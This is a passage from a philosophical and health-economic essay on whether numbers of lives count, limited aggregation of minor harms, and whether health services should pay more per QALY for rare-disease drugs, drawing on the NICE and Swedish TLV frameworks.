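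Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman do not think a chance of armour is itself a good. On their view, the commander owes the soldiers armour, and someone who draws the losing ticket has received nothing that could protect her. Supporters of the lottery can answer that a person with a claim to help should not be ruled out in advance because of the size of her group. Their case is strongest when the groups are nearly equal in size, because the lottery then leads to few additional deaths, and without it the smaller group would get nothing over a slight difference in numbers.

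### Which harms can be added together?

In the cases so far, everyone at risk has faced death. When the harms differ, many people who are willing to count lives become reluctant to add the harms together. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to count sore throats*, describe one case that supports adding and one that counts against it. In the first, it seems right to save 1,000 people from full-body paralysis rather than one person from death. In the second, which comes from Scanlon, a man called Jones is receiving agonising electric shocks in a broadcasting station, and the only way to rescue him is to interrupt the end of the World Cup final. It seems wrong to leave him there, however many people are watching.

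Limited aggregation is meant to fit both judgements. It holds that many smaller claims can outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough by comparison. Enough cases of paralysis could therefore outweigh a death, but no number of people missing a football match could outweigh one person's agony.

Parfit offers a different explanation of such cases, which is that people may favour the person with the large claim because she would otherwise be the worst off. He asks whether someone should save one person with arthritis from blindness, or save any number of blind people from arthritis. Losing one's sight is the larger harm, but a blind person who developed arthritis would be just as badly off as an arthritic person who went blind. Anyone who hesitates here may care about how badly off people end up rather than the size of the harm prevented. But Parfit also allows that a claim can be more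 urgent even when meeting it does not prevent the worse outcome, which leaves room for limited aggregation.

It is harder to decide when a minor harm may break a tie. *Aggregation and two moral methods* (Kamm, 2005) describes a rescuer who can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Someone who adds up all the benefits would choose the second option. Many people think it would be disrespectful to let a sore throat decide who lives, and that the rescuer should toss a coin.

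Bourguignon and Mossé explain this judgement by arguing that, without the sore throat, both people in danger would have a claim to a fair procedure, and so to a 50 per cent chance of living. If the sore throat breaks the tie, one of them loses that chance. No number of sore throats can outweigh that loss, they argue, so a sore throat may not break the tie. Kamm holds that preventing a more serious harm, the paralysis of one leg, could decide between two deaths, even though no number of people with one paralysed leg could outweigh a death. The explanation fits this too, since a claim to a 50 per cent chance of living is weaker than a claim to be saved from certain death, and a lesser harm can weigh against it.

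The authors offer this to explain the judgement, not to prove it correct. Someone who thinks fairness has no weight, or that sore throats can outweigh a 50% chance of survival, can accept the explanation and still choose whom to save based on the sore throat.

It also has an odd consequence when there are many groups. Suppose an authority can prevent only one of 1,000 dangers, each of which will kill one person. A fair lottery would give each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved. If small chances make for weak claims, then a fairly minor extra benefit could settle which danger the authority prevents. With enough dangers, even sparing someone a sore throat could settle it. Others may hold that a fair chance keeps much of its importance however small it becomes. On that view, choosing on the basis of a sore throat is worse with 1,000 dangers than with two, because it takes a fair chance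 away from many more people.

Real dangers usually cause a mixture of deaths, severe injuries and mild ones, which creates a further difficulty for limited aggregation. In a choice between saving one person from death and saving 1,001 people from a mild illness, limited aggregation favours the one. Suppose that one death balances ten severe illnesses, and that ten severe illnesses balance 1,000 mild ones. If ten people with a severe illness are added to each side, some theorists would now save the second group, because its ten severe illnesses balance the death and its 1,001 mild illnesses just outweigh the ten severe ones on the other side. Adding the same ten claims to each side has reversed the decision. Bourguignon and Mossé reply that a single mild illness would then deprive someone of a half chance of life, so nobody who would toss a coin in Kamm's case should accept the reversal. An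 authority would at least need to settle this question before it could use limited aggregation to compare whole safety programmes.

### F against S

Two versions of the authority's choice make the disagreement clearer. In the first, F kills 100 people and S kills ten. In the second, S still kills ten, but F gives each of the 10 million residents a three-day sore throat. In both, the comparison is between the people who would actually suffer the harm, leaving aside whether a person's claim is weaker if they will probably never be harmed.

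| View | F kills 100, S kills ten | F causes 10 million sore throats, S kills ten |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all harm | F | F |
| Taurek | Either, or a coin toss | S |
| Compare individuals, never add | Either, or a coin toss | S |
| Lottery weighted by numbers | F, with ten chances in eleven | F almost certainly, unless minor harms have no ticket |
| Limited aggregation | F | S |

On the first view, preventing the sore throats takes priority because there are so many of them. If each takes away a tenth of a person's quality of life for three days, the total loss is about 8,200 QALYs. Ten deaths that each take away forty healthy years add up to a loss of 400. The two losses would be equal at roughly half a million sore throats. An official can avoid this result by giving minor illness no weight, but then she could never justify spending anything on it. Limited aggregation lets her count sore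 throats when she compares them with other minor harms, and ignore them when the alternative is saving lives.

Taurek would probably choose S in the second version. He suggests that when the difference between two losses is large enough, the person facing the smaller loss should himself prefer that the other be spared, and someone with a sore throat is surely in that position. His reason would not be that the greater loss always comes first.

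A weighted lottery is plausible when everyone faces the same harm, but it gives absurd results when the harms differ. If there were 10 million tickets for sore throats and ten for deaths, S, which would prevent the deaths, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen. Supporters of the lottery therefore need a theory of which claims deserve a ticket, and limited aggregation could provide one.

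Many choices fall between these extremes. If F caused 100 cases of full-body paralysis instead of 100 deaths, limited aggregation would let the authority weigh them against the ten deaths from S. The authority would still have to decide whether ten cases of paralysis outweigh one death, because the theory doesn't specify how many cases are equivalent to a death.

### When the many are millions

The coin toss is hardest to accept when the numbers are very unequal. Taurek says he would toss a coin between one person and fifty. Sanders (1988), in *Why the Numbers Should Sometimes Count*, applies the same reasoning to one person against ten billion, where it still gives everyone a 50 per cent chance. According to Cohen, Sanders rejects the view when the difference is huge, but leaves open that it might hold for one against five. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, would toss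 a coin only when the difference is small enough, as it may be between 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001. He thinks numbers always count, but that giving everyone an equal chance can sometimes matter more.

A defender of Taurek will say that the size of the larger group should make no difference. Each person in that group loses no more because millions of others die too, and none of them loses more than the person on the other side. If this reasoning is sound for five people, it is hard to see at what number it would stop being sound. That consistency is part of the view's appeal, but anyone who is certain that numbers matter when ten billion people would die has a reason to doubt the argument about five.

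Taurek has a better answer for public bodies. He imagines a volcanic island with many people in the north, a few in the south and one Coast Guard ship between them. He accepts that the captain may have a duty to sail north, and justifies this by the same appeal to self-interest that supports minimising expected deaths. The islanders own the ship together, and each would have agreed to a policy of saving the larger group before knowing where they would be when the volcano erupted. The captain can cite that agreement to the people he leaves behind, without telling them that their deaths matter less.

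But Taurek notes that the defence fails if a minority has always lived in the south. They know the ship will go north, so they pay for a service worth less to them than to everyone else. The S group, whose members know who they are, is in much the same position.

Taurek thinks such a minority could hold out for a fairer policy, a lower contribution or some benefit elsewhere. Government spending as a whole might already compensate them, but he had no hope of finding a clear argument for this. Parfit's simpler solution is that the five should pay David's share if they want a rescue service that will save them rather than him. In the running example, a $10 million budget costs each resident one dollar a year. Refunding that dollar to the S group would answer the complaint that they pay for other people's safety, but they would still face a 1 in 100 risk of dying each year.

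## Does formal equality forbid giving rare harms less?

Even with a refund, the S group would still have a complaint about the price limit, which denies them their safeguard because too few people share its cost. Patients with rare diseases can make the same complaint about the medicines they need, which regulators call orphan drugs. In the European Union, a drug can qualify as an orphan drug if it treats a life-threatening or chronically disabling condition that affects no more than five in 10,000 people.

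### How a fixed cost shuts out a small group

Suppose a remedy costs £5 million to develop, however many people need it, and almost nothing to produce. If 100 people would die without it, it costs £50,000 per life saved. If only ten would die without it, it costs £500,000 per life saved. A health service that pays up to £200,000 to save a life will buy the remedy for the larger group and refuse it to the smaller one. Yet the remedy works equally well in both groups, and every patient in either group would die without it. The official who applies the limit need not know how large the groups are.

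In effect, the limit sets a minimum group size, because £5 million divided by £200,000 is 25. If each course of treatment also costs £20,000 to produce, the price per life saved in a group of n people is

£5,000,000 ÷ n + £20,000

and the minimum rises to 28. What matters is how many people will use the remedy before something better replaces it. A disease that strikes ten new people a year provides 100 patients over ten years, so a developer who could count on all of them would need only £50,000 from each towards the development cost. A developer who expected a rival drug after one year would need £500,000.

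Development costs are high partly because most attempts fail. A Swedish government inquiry, Regeringen's *Pris, tillgång och service* (2012), gives an estimate that only about one in 7,500 research candidates reaches the market, usually after eight to twelve years. TLV (2025), the Swedish agency that decides which medicines to subsidise, gives large fixed costs as its economic reason for accepting a higher price per QALY when a condition is both very rare and very severe.

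*Guidance on priority setting in health care (GPS-Health)* describes the same mechanism, but also holds that "Rarity is in itself not ethically relevant." Many people on both sides of the debate would agree. Some conclude that a health service should ignore rarity and apply one price limit to everyone, while others think it should raise the limit for small groups so that rarity no longer decides who gets treated.

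### The case for a higher limit

Carlsson and colleagues argued for a higher limit in an appendix to the Swedish inquiry. The inquiry had asked them, among other things, whether the country's ethical rules for health care allowed society to pay more per unit of health for orphan drugs. The three rules are a principle of human dignity, a principle of need and solidarity, and a principle of cost-effectiveness. Sandman describes them in *Etisk analys* as forming a whole. Carlsson and colleagues argue roughly as follows.

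1. Morally irrelevant features of a patient group should not affect its members' chances of treatment and good health.
2. The size of the group is morally irrelevant.
3. When few patients share the cost of developing a drug, the drug costs more for each unit of health it provides.
4. A single price limit can therefore deny a small group a treatment as effective as those that larger groups receive.
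5. So when a condition is severe and the drug works, the health service should try to bring down the price, and in some cases should pay more than it normally would.

Under this conclusion, small groups do not get priority merely because they are small. If the ten patients could get their remedy for £50,000 each, they would be due nothing extra. The conclusion also doesn't justify funding drugs that are poor value because they work badly. Carlsson and colleagues recommend special treatment for drugs against very rare and severe conditions whether or not the manufacturer has obtained orphan status, since the manufacturers of some comparable drugs never applied for it.

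In a separate argument about compassion, Carlsson and colleagues say that people may feel safer or simply be glad if they know their society helps those in desperate situations. They think cost-effectiveness calculations should include this benefit, but they do not know how large it is. An official who adds up all benefits could accept this argument without accepting any claim about equality.

The argument from equality depends on what it means for group size to "affect" a patient's chances. An official might turn a patient away because her disease is rare, which would plainly breach the first premise, or because of the treatment's price, which is high because her disease is rare. In 2010, according to the appendix, TLV thought the law did not allow it to treat patients differently based on how common their disease was. It accepted worse cost-effectiveness for some orphan drugs, but only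 because the diseases were severe. TLV was then applying formal equality to the reasons for its decisions, whereas Carlsson and colleagues apply it to the results.

### Direct and indirect causes of a high price

Critics of the argument reply that cost bears directly on priority, because spending on one patient leaves less for others, while group size matters only because it affects cost. Many other things also affect cost. Past governments may have neglected research on a disease, scientists may have tried the wrong approach first, or patients' genes and metabolism may make the disease expensive to treat. Most of these causes are as morally irrelevant in themselves as group size. If a health service corrected for all of them, the critics argue, cost would no longer count at all.

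Suppose three patients each need a drug that costs £500,000 per life saved. The first patient's drug is expensive because few people have her disease. The second's is expensive because it must be grown in living cells, which is costly at any scale. The third's is expensive because researchers spent decades failing to find a treatment before they succeeded. None of the patients chose the cause of the high price. If the service pays for the first patient because that cause has nothing to do with her claim, it seems to have the same reason to pay for the other two.

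But a health service that corrects for some causes of cost need not correct for all of them, or correct fully for any. It could raise its limit from £200,000 to £300,000 for small groups. The £5 million remedy would then be available to groups of 17 or more, but cost would still matter, because the service would refuse the remedy to a group of ten. The objection does show that supporters of a higher limit need a reason for correcting for group size rather than other causes of cost, and a rule for how much more to pay. Ignoring cost altogether would not help them, because someone who thinks cost never matters has no reason to favour rare diseases over common ones.

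The critics allow an exception for injustices that people have created. If a state made people it considered genetically inferior pay a larger share of their drug bills, the health service should correct for the extra cost or, better, the state should abolish the rule. The critics say rarity is different because it is not an injustice of this kind.

Defenders answer that genes are not an injustice either, and that the injustice in the example comes from how institutions treat people with certain genes. Similarly, a disease may be rare by nature, but people decided to leave drug development to firms that must make a profit and to judge every drug by the same price limit. The two cases still clearly differ in one way, because nobody who sets a price limit thinks patients with rare diseases are inferior. That difference settles the matter only if contempt is all that formal equality forbids.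 A public building with steps and no ramp keeps out wheelchair users even if the architect felt no contempt for them, and many people would call that unfair. However, disability access laws usually require only reasonable adjustments, so cost still limits what others must do.

### Interpreters, heart attacks and dementia

Defenders of a higher limit also point out that health services already pay extra for some patients because of features that have no bearing on how much they need care. Doctors find the signs of a heart attack harder to read in women than in men, so hospitals give women additional tests. Patients with severe dementia may forget to take their heart medicine, so nurses spend time giving it to them. Patients who do not speak the local language get an interpreter. Few people would accept a health service that refused to do these things because the patients cost more. Anyone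 who objects to paying extra for small groups must either explain how group size differs from sex, dementia or language, or accept that the service should stop paying in these cases too.

The most obvious difference is cost. The heart test costs about €25. Even if a hospital had to test 500 women to save one life, it would pay only €12,500, far below the limit in the example. A service that considered only cost-effectiveness would still buy the test. In the fixed-cost example, each life saved in the small group costs £450,000 more than one saved in the large group.

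Defenders recognise that equality makes no practical difference when a treatment is below the limit. They think this counts against the critics, whose view would make formal equality a mere symbol that officials invoke when it changes nothing. But the three examples do not show that health services reject the critics' view. To show this, defenders would need a case in which a service knowingly paid above its limit for the sake of equality. Suppose a patient spoke a language that only a handful of people could interpret, and bringing one of them to the hospital would add £450,000 to the cost of saving her life. The hospital would surely look for a cheaper way to communicate. If there were none, it would be much less obvious that the hospital should pay than it is for an ordinary interpreter.

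Defenders deny that the size of the extra cost matters in principle, because even €25 takes something from other patients. They think a larger opportunity cost should make a health service look harder for cheaper ways to treat people equally. This is a fair answer to anyone who says equality has no weight. But a reason strong enough to justify €25 may be too weak to justify £450,000, so the ordinary cases cannot show that a health service should pay for the rare drug.

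The cases also differ in whether the extra cost can fall. Heart tests may become cheaper, and software may replace some interpreters, but a rare disease will always have few patients to share the cost of developing a treatment. Defenders conclude that these patients have an especially strong claim, because they cannot escape their disadvantage. But the patients who lose out to pay for them would also go on losing out.

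The patients' wider circumstances also differ. Women with heart disease are part of a large group of patients who have many effective and affordable treatments. People with rare diseases are often ill from a young age, with severe and chronic conditions that few doctors understand. Their hardship is a better reason for helping them, though not every rare disease involves such hardship, and some common ones do.

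Some of the defenders' evidence comes from cost-effectiveness analysis itself. Analysts usually use average costs for a whole patient group, so that treatment for patients who live far from a hospital or need more help is not judged separately against the price limit. When the Swedish agency counts the value of people's work, it uses an average income for men and women together, because women's lower pay would otherwise make their treatment look like worse value. The income example is stronger than the interpreter example, because the agency deliberately alters its calculation for the sake of equality.

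Even if averaging costs within a group is acceptable, averaging them across groups can lead a health service to save fewer people. Buying the remedy for both the 100 patients and the ten would cost £10 million and save 110 people, at an average of about £91,000 each, which is well within the limit of £200,000. If the service bought it only for the 100, it could spend the other £5 million on treatments at the limit and save 25 more people, for a total of 125. Buying the remedy for both groups would therefore result in 15 more deaths, which the average cost doesn't show.

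Defenders also argue that critics cannot treat the existing price limit as neutral. In theory, the budget and the effectiveness of treatments determine the limit, but real limits also reflect political decisions and values. Sweden's upper limit gradually rose from €50,000–€100,000 per QALY to €100,000–€130,000. A country that can change its limit can also consider how much weight to give equality. It will still face an opportunity cost, though, because money spent on one drug can't be spent on something else, whatever the official limit is.

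### How much more should a health service pay?

The defenders claim only that formal equality should count when other things are equal, which is a weaker conclusion than the examples suggest. If two conditions are equally severe and their treatments work equally well, but one treatment is more expensive because of an irrelevant difference between the patients, a health service has some reason to pay the higher price. They leave open how much more it should pay, which they think depends on how scarce money is and whether the burden on other patients can be fair.

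That leaves most of the practical question unanswered. Suppose the service would let 11 people die elsewhere to save ten people from a small group. It would pay up to £220,000 per life, because ten lives at that price cost as much as 11 at £200,000. Under the new limit, groups of 23 and 24 could have the £5 million remedy, but smaller groups still could not. To cover the group of ten, the service would have to let 25 people die elsewhere. Both policies give equality some weight, and the argument does not show which one is right.

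The sacrifice adds up over many purchases, even if a single purchase for a small group is cheap for a national health service and may seem tolerable. Carlsson and colleagues report that there are 5,000 to 8,000 rare diseases, which affect 27 to 36 million people in the European Union. If a service bought 1,000 remedies on the terms of the example, it would spend £5 billion to save 10,000 people, when the same sum could save 25,000 at the ordinary limit. Groups can also become smaller without anyone's condition changing. As researchers learn more about genes, they may divide common diseases such as diabetes and high blood pressure into many subtypes, each with its own drug. If a higher limit applied to every small group, many patients with what is now a common disease would eventually qualify.

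*A systematic review of moral reasons on orphan drug reimbursement* (Zimmermann, Eichinger and Baumgartner, 2021) found 37 articles in which authors argued that health services could afford orphan drugs because each has so few users. In 27 articles, authors rejected this argument because the drugs together cost a great deal and their number is growing.

The review covers 243 articles and lists 29 reasons for and ten against giving orphan drugs special status, which means judging them by different criteria from other drugs. Equality or equity comes up in 194 of the articles, in arguments on both sides. Some authors think equal treatment requires the same criteria for every drug, and others think it requires the same access for every patient.

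| Authors' conclusion on special status | Articles |
|---|---|
| In favour | 97 |
| In favour under certain conditions | 82 |
| Against | 31 |
| Unclear | 33 |

These figures show where opinion lies, but counting reasons cannot show which side is right. Zimmermann and colleagues aimed to collect arguments, not judge their quality, and many of the 29 reasons overlap. The most common reason against special status is that it reduces the total health a budget can buy. Of the 63 articles that mention this reason, 19 favour special status anyway, either rejecting the reason or giving other reasons more weight. The balance also varies by field. In philosophy and bioethics, 13 articles support special status and four oppose it, while in the social sciences two support it and seven oppose it.

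*Should we accept a higher cost per health improvement for orphan drugs?* (2021) separates three kinds of argument. Arguments from substantial equality, which concern how well off people should be, do not support a higher price for orphan drugs. Someone who wants people to have equally good health should favour those in the worst health, who may have a common disease. Arguments from formal equality may support a higher price, but only if people can settle several moral and factual questions. One of these is how much health other patients should have to give up, which is a question of opportunity cost, the third kind of argument.

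### Rarity or severity?

Campaigns for orphan drugs usually feature people who are dying or in constant pain. Some philosophers think this is why refusing them treatment seems so wrong. On their view, each person has an equal claim to help, a severe illness gives someone a stronger claim than a mild one, and the number of people who share the illness makes no difference. They test this with four choices between a common and a rare disease. In each, a health service can afford to cure everyone with one disease or everyone with the other, at the same total cost, so curing the common disease always produces more health.

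| Choice | To maximise total health | To respect equal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mild common or mild rare | Common | Common |
| Severe common or severe rare | Common | Common, or an equal or weighted chance |
| Severe common or mild rare | Common | Common |
| Mild common or severe rare | Common | Rare |

A concern for equal claims favours the rare disease only in the last case, where it is also more severe. If rarity mattered in itself, there would be some reason to favour the rare disease even when the two are equally severe. Supporters of this view find no such reason and conclude that health services should vary their price limits according to severity alone.

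Carlsson and colleagues could accept all four verdicts. The choice between two severe diseases resembles the fixed-cost example, in which £5 million saves either 100 people or ten, and their argument doesn't require a service to save the ten first. They ask whether the service should also treat the ten after treating the 100. The money would then come from some other treatment. If that treatment relieves a mild condition, severity is a reason to treat the ten instead. If it would save 25 people from dying, severity is no reason to prefer the ten, but formal equality still is. The two views therefore disagree only when a severe rare disease competes for money with equally severe conditions that cost less to treat.

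A policy based on severity could also cost more than one based on rarity. If a service raised its limit to £500,000 for every fatal disease, it would save the group of ten, but it would also have to buy a £400,000 drug for each of 10,000 patients with a common fatal disease, at a total cost of £4 billion. Supporters would want to take the money from the treatment of mild conditions, but that budget might not be large enough.

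Severity is also harder to define than rarity. It can refer to how badly off a patient has been, how badly off she is now, how badly off she will become without treatment, or how soon she needs help. These measures can rank patients differently. A young woman with a slow fatal disease may feel well today, while an old man in severe pain may have had eighty healthy years. *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* defends basing concern for severity on prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off, rather than on egalitarianism, which objects to gaps between people. If severity depended on a gap, a patient's illness could become more or less severe because other people's health had changed. Her claim would then depend on facts about others, which also seems to be the problem with letting group size decide.

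Supporters of the severity view do see a problem with how firms choose which drugs to develop. A firm that needs a return on its investment looks for a large and wealthy market, so it may neglect severe diseases that few people have and tropical diseases that afflict many people who cannot pay. Research subsidies for rare diseases help only the first group of patients. Subsidies for severe diseases that the market neglects could help both.

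### Bad luck in numbers

In *Rare diseases in healthcare priority setting*, Albertsen (2022) rejects four arguments for giving rare diseases special priority. The first appeals to the public's values, but the evidence on public opinion does not support it. The second appeals to luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own. The third appeals to the difficulty of gathering knowledge about rare diseases, and the fourth to the incentive that high prices give drug developers. Albertsen thinks the last three may justify generous funding, but not for rare diseases as such, because each would either include many common diseases or leave out some rare ones.

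A policy can be justified despite this mismatch. Officials often use a simple test in place of what they care about, such as a voting age instead of a measure of maturity. Rarity is relatively easy to check, and TLV combines it with a requirement that the condition be very severe. But the mismatch is a more serious problem for the argument from equality, because a patient with a common disease who loses her treatment under the policy can ask why someone whose situation is no worse than hers should have a higher limit.

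Albertsen later helped develop an argument that concerns rarity more directly. Andersen, Albertsen and colleagues (2026), in *Size Does Matter! Prioritizing Rare Diseases for Luck Egalitarian Reasons*, call it the argument from "bad numbers luck". It is a version of what luck egalitarians call bad price luck, the misfortune of needing something that happens to be expensive. Two people may be equally unlucky in their illness, but one also has the bad luck that few others need the same drug. On this view, that is a further unfair disadvantage, and it might justify special priority. Andersen and colleagues discuss paying more, changing how health services make these decisions, and giving rare diseases more attention in society generally.

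The argument explains why two equally severe diseases might deserve different treatment, which an appeal to severity cannot do. It also doesn't require showing that anyone has discriminated against the smaller group. But it is open to the critics' earlier objection about indirect causes. Patients also face high prices through bad luck when their drug has to be grown in living cells, or when researchers failed for decades to treat their disease. A luck egalitarian has as much reason to compensate these patients as those with rare diseases. She could accept that and compensate everyone for unchosen costs, but then rarity would be only one of many grounds for paying more, and the total cost would be much higher.

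If the service spends £5 million on the group of ten, it cuts a treatment that could have saved 25 other people, who did not choose to depend on that treatment either. They were lucky that their treatment was cheap, but it is hard to see why that should oblige them to go without it. Bad numbers luck may be a reason to spread the cost of rare diseases across all taxpayers, but it is a weaker reason to let more people die.

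### From patients to the S group and the catastrophe

S fits the argument closely. The harm is severe, the safeguard works, and its price of £5 million per death averted exceeds the £2 million limit only because the group is small. On Carlsson and colleagues' view, the authority should first try to lower the price. It might adapt a safeguard that already exists for a larger group, or look for other towns with the same danger. If two other groups of the same size split the development cost equally with this one, and development made up the whole cost, the price would fall to about £1.7 million, below the limit.

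If the price stays at £5 million, the difficulty is the same as with drugs. Formal equality does not show that one death from S should count as much as the five deaths from F that the same money would prevent. Severity does not show this either, because S and F both kill.

A better argument for the S group is that each member faces a high risk, regardless of the group's size. A ceiling on individual risk, like HSE's, would address that complaint.

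C differs because everyone shares the danger. Suppose the authority could remove it for £5 million a year, or 50p per resident. This would prevent ten expected deaths at £500,000 each, the same price per life as treating the ten patients with the rare disease, so a £200,000 limit would rule out both. But the ten patients can complain that other people with equal needs get treatment because more of them share the cost. No resident can make that complaint about C, because everyone already shares the cost. Removing the danger is poor value because the catastrophe will probably not happen.

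Carlsson and colleagues limit their conclusion to treatments that are poor value mainly because the group is small, so it does not apply to C. Low probability also differs from small group size in that it reduces the protection the money can be expected to buy, rather than raising the cost of each unit of protection. Anyone who thinks the authority should spend more on C has to argue either that improbable deaths deserve more weight than their probability gives them, or that 100,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 100,000 separate ones.

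## What happens when health systems pay more for rare diseases?

England and Sweden both accept a higher price per QALY for some drugs because few people need them. England has a separate programme with a price limit several times the ordinary one, while Sweden raises its limit as a condition becomes rarer. Both also require the disease to be severe, so neither pays more for rarity alone.

### England's two limits

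In April 2026 England's ordinary limit rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The government had announced the rise in December 2025 as part of a trade deal with the United States, according to *Benchmarking the UK’s cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026), a report from the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body. NICE says no earlier government had changed the core limit. It expects the change to add three to five medicines a year to the 70 or so it already recommends.

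NICE counts every QALY equally by default, but it gives extra weight to those gained by people with severe conditions, whether rare or common. To judge severity, it estimates how much future health a patient will lose under current treatment, compared with other people of the same age and sex. If the loss is at least 12 QALYs, or 85 per cent of the patient's future health, each QALY gained counts as 1.2. If it is at least 18 QALYs, or 95 per cent, each counts as 1.7. At the top of the new range, these weights raise the limit to £42,000 and £59,500 per QALY.

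The separate programme is for what NICE calls highly specialised technologies. NICE's *Highly specialised technologies* lists the criteria. The disease must affect no more than one person in 50,000 in England, or roughly 1,200 people. It must be lifelong and place an exceptional burden on patients and their families. No more than 300 people may be eligible for the drug. The drug must be an innovation rather than a new use for an old medicine, and existing care must be inadequate.

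The limit for these drugs starts at £100,000 per QALY. If each patient gains more than ten QALYs over a lifetime, NICE raises the limit in equal steps, up to £300,000 at 30 QALYs.

| QALYs gained per patient | Limit per QALY | Highest extra cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £100,000 | £1 million |
| 20 | £200,000 | £4 million |
| 30 | £300,000 | £9 million |

A drug that does three times as much good can therefore cost nine times as much. Only fairly young patients can gain 30 years of full health, so the highest limits will mostly apply to treatments for children and young adults.

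NICE says it pays more because it is difficult to develop medicines and gather evidence when there are very few patients. But the Office of Health Economics' *Appraising ultra orphan drugs* (2018) found no empirical basis for the £100,000 figure and called it arbitrary. The report suggested that NICE could consider what the public wants, effects beyond the patients' own health, or the price that would give drug companies a return on their investment.

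### Sweden's rarity index

Sweden has tried to calculate that price, starting from the three principles for health care that its parliament adopted in 1997. The first is human dignity, which means that everyone has equal worth and the same rights, whatever their personal characteristics or role in society. The second is need and solidarity, which means that resources go first to where needs are greatest. The third is cost-effectiveness, which means that costs should be reasonable in relation to health gains.

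The government bill ranked the principles in that order. Human dignity comes first, but it mainly rules out certain reasons for refusing care, such as a patient's social position, and is little help in choosing between two patients with equal needs. In practice, the subsidy agency, TLV, weighs the principles together. It accepts a higher cost per QALY as severity increases, usually up to about SEK 1 million for very severe conditions.

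TLV's *Strengthened access to medicines for rare diseases* (2023) proposed accepting higher costs for some drugs because the condition they treat is rare. The agency had once thought the law ruled this out. It put a new framework into practice in January 2025. TLV's *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), the general guidelines that took effect on 1 October 2026, confirm that the agency may now pay more per QALY for the rarer of two equally severe conditions.

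To qualify, a condition must be very rare and very severe, and the drug must bring a clinically relevant benefit. TLV measures rarity with an index:

rarity index = 3 × new patients a year + 0.4 × people with the condition during the year

A condition with an index above about 100 does not qualify for a higher cost limit. For example, a condition with ten new patients a year and 100 patients in total scores 70 and qualifies. A condition with 20 new patients a year and 200 in total scores 140, so the usual limit applies. Below 100, TLV accepts a higher cost as the index falls, but it accepts less if the evidence is uncertain.

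The index comes from an estimate of what companies need to earn. TLV assumes that a drug costs SEK 10 billion to develop and bring into production, and that Sweden should pay 1 per cent of this, in line with its share of the combined GDP of the OECD countries. To recover that SEK 100 million over ten years with a return of 10 per cent a year, a company would need roughly SEK 16 million annually. That is about SEK 0.8 million per new patient if 20 patients start treatment each year, and about SEK 3.3 million if five do. TLV calculated that the usual limit is high enough for an average drug once there are more than about 20 new patients a year, but raised the cut-off to 30 because its assumptions are uncertain.

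New patients count for more in the index because of how the price limit works. The limit applies to the whole course of treatment, so a drug that patients take for twenty years must cost half as much per year as one that brings the same benefit in ten. The longer treatment also has twice as many people taking it at any time. The two effects cancel out, so the company's yearly income depends on how many people start treatment. A company with a one-off cure can also sell it to everyone who is already ill when the drug arrives. TLV could have used a different formula for each kind of drug, but then two drugs for the same condition would have had different limits.

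Unlike the argument from formal equality, TLV's method gives a rule for how much more to pay. But the amount depends on what drug companies need to earn, and the calculation leaves out how much care other patients should give up. A country's fair share of a drug's cost might buy far more health if spent on other care.

Early decisions suggest that the policy has raised prices considerably. In *Implications of a Newly Introduced Rarity-Based Pricing Framework in Sweden*, Molnár, Yngvesson and colleagues at a Stockholm consultancy reviewed Swedish decisions up to June 2026. Of the 13 medicines they identified, TLV had approved 11 for at least one use, and the published costs were SEK 2–3.5 million per QALY. Norway had recommended five of the same medicines and Denmark another five. The review can't show how many of these drugs Sweden would have approved without the index, and the researchers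 selected drugs by searching Swedish documents for terms such as "rarity index".

### The patients who lose

McCabe, Claxton and Tsuchiya (2005), in *Orphan drugs and the NHS*, made the best-known case against paying more. They imagine two diseases that are alike except that J is rare and costs £1,000 per person to treat, while K is common and costs £100. With a budget of £1,000, the health service can treat either one person with J or ten people with K. Choosing J, they argue, means valuing that person's health ten times as highly as the health of someone with K, though most people would say it is wrong to leave someone with J untreated just because the disease is rare.

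A supporter of equal access could reply that paying more corrects a disadvantage without ranking anyone's health higher. Still, nine more people would go untreated than if the service had chosen K.

McCabe and colleagues also reject the usual practical reasons for an exception. They see no reason for society to cover the cost of developing a drug that costs more than society thinks its benefits are worth. They also don't think weak evidence justifies special rules. A mistake about a rare disease affects fewer people, so ordinary methods already allow a health service to decide on less evidence. This answers part of NICE's reason for its higher limit, although weaker evidence may also lead NICE to approve more drugs that turn out not to work.

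In their example, everyone can see who loses, but in a real health service nobody knows who will lose care to pay for the drug. The patients with the rare disease have doctors, families and campaigners who can speak for them. To cover the cost, a hospital might leave a nursing post vacant, or a clinic might take longer to see people with heart disease. Some of those who lose may be severely ill, and some may have rare diseases themselves. Their losses are just as real, but none of them will find out that a particular drug was the cause.

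Economists can estimate the size of the loss without knowing who bears it. Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS in England gained one QALY for roughly every £13,000 of extra spending. They compared spending with death rates across local areas and made assumptions about how spending affects quality of life, so the figure is uncertain. But NICE's limits are so much higher that only a very large error would change the conclusion about drugs for very rare diseases.

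Suppose 40 patients each gain ten QALYs from a drug that costs £100,000 per QALY. Together they gain 400 QALYs for £40 million. If the NHS could have gained a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, other patients lose about 2,670 QALYs, or 6.7 for each one gained. The next table repeats the calculation at other prices and adds a more optimistic case in which care elsewhere costs £30,000 per QALY.

| Price of the new drug per QALY | QALYs lost per QALY gained, if care elsewhere costs £15,000 | The same, if care elsewhere costs £30,000 |
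|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| £35,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| £59,500 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| £100,000 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| £300,000 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

In the optimistic case, a drug for a common disease at £25,000 per QALY improves health overall. With a drug at £100,000 per QALY, other patients still lose more than three times as much health as its users gain. NICE accepts this in principle, describing an "inevitable reduction in overall health gain" as a consequence of the higher limit.

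The same table shows that ordinary drugs can also do more harm than good. *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute...* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) covers 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. The drugs brought an estimated 3.75 million QALYs to nearly 20 million patients, at an extra cost of £75 billion. Existing NHS services would have produced 5 million QALYs with that money, at £15,000 per QALY, so by this estimate patients as a whole lost about 1.25 million QALYs.

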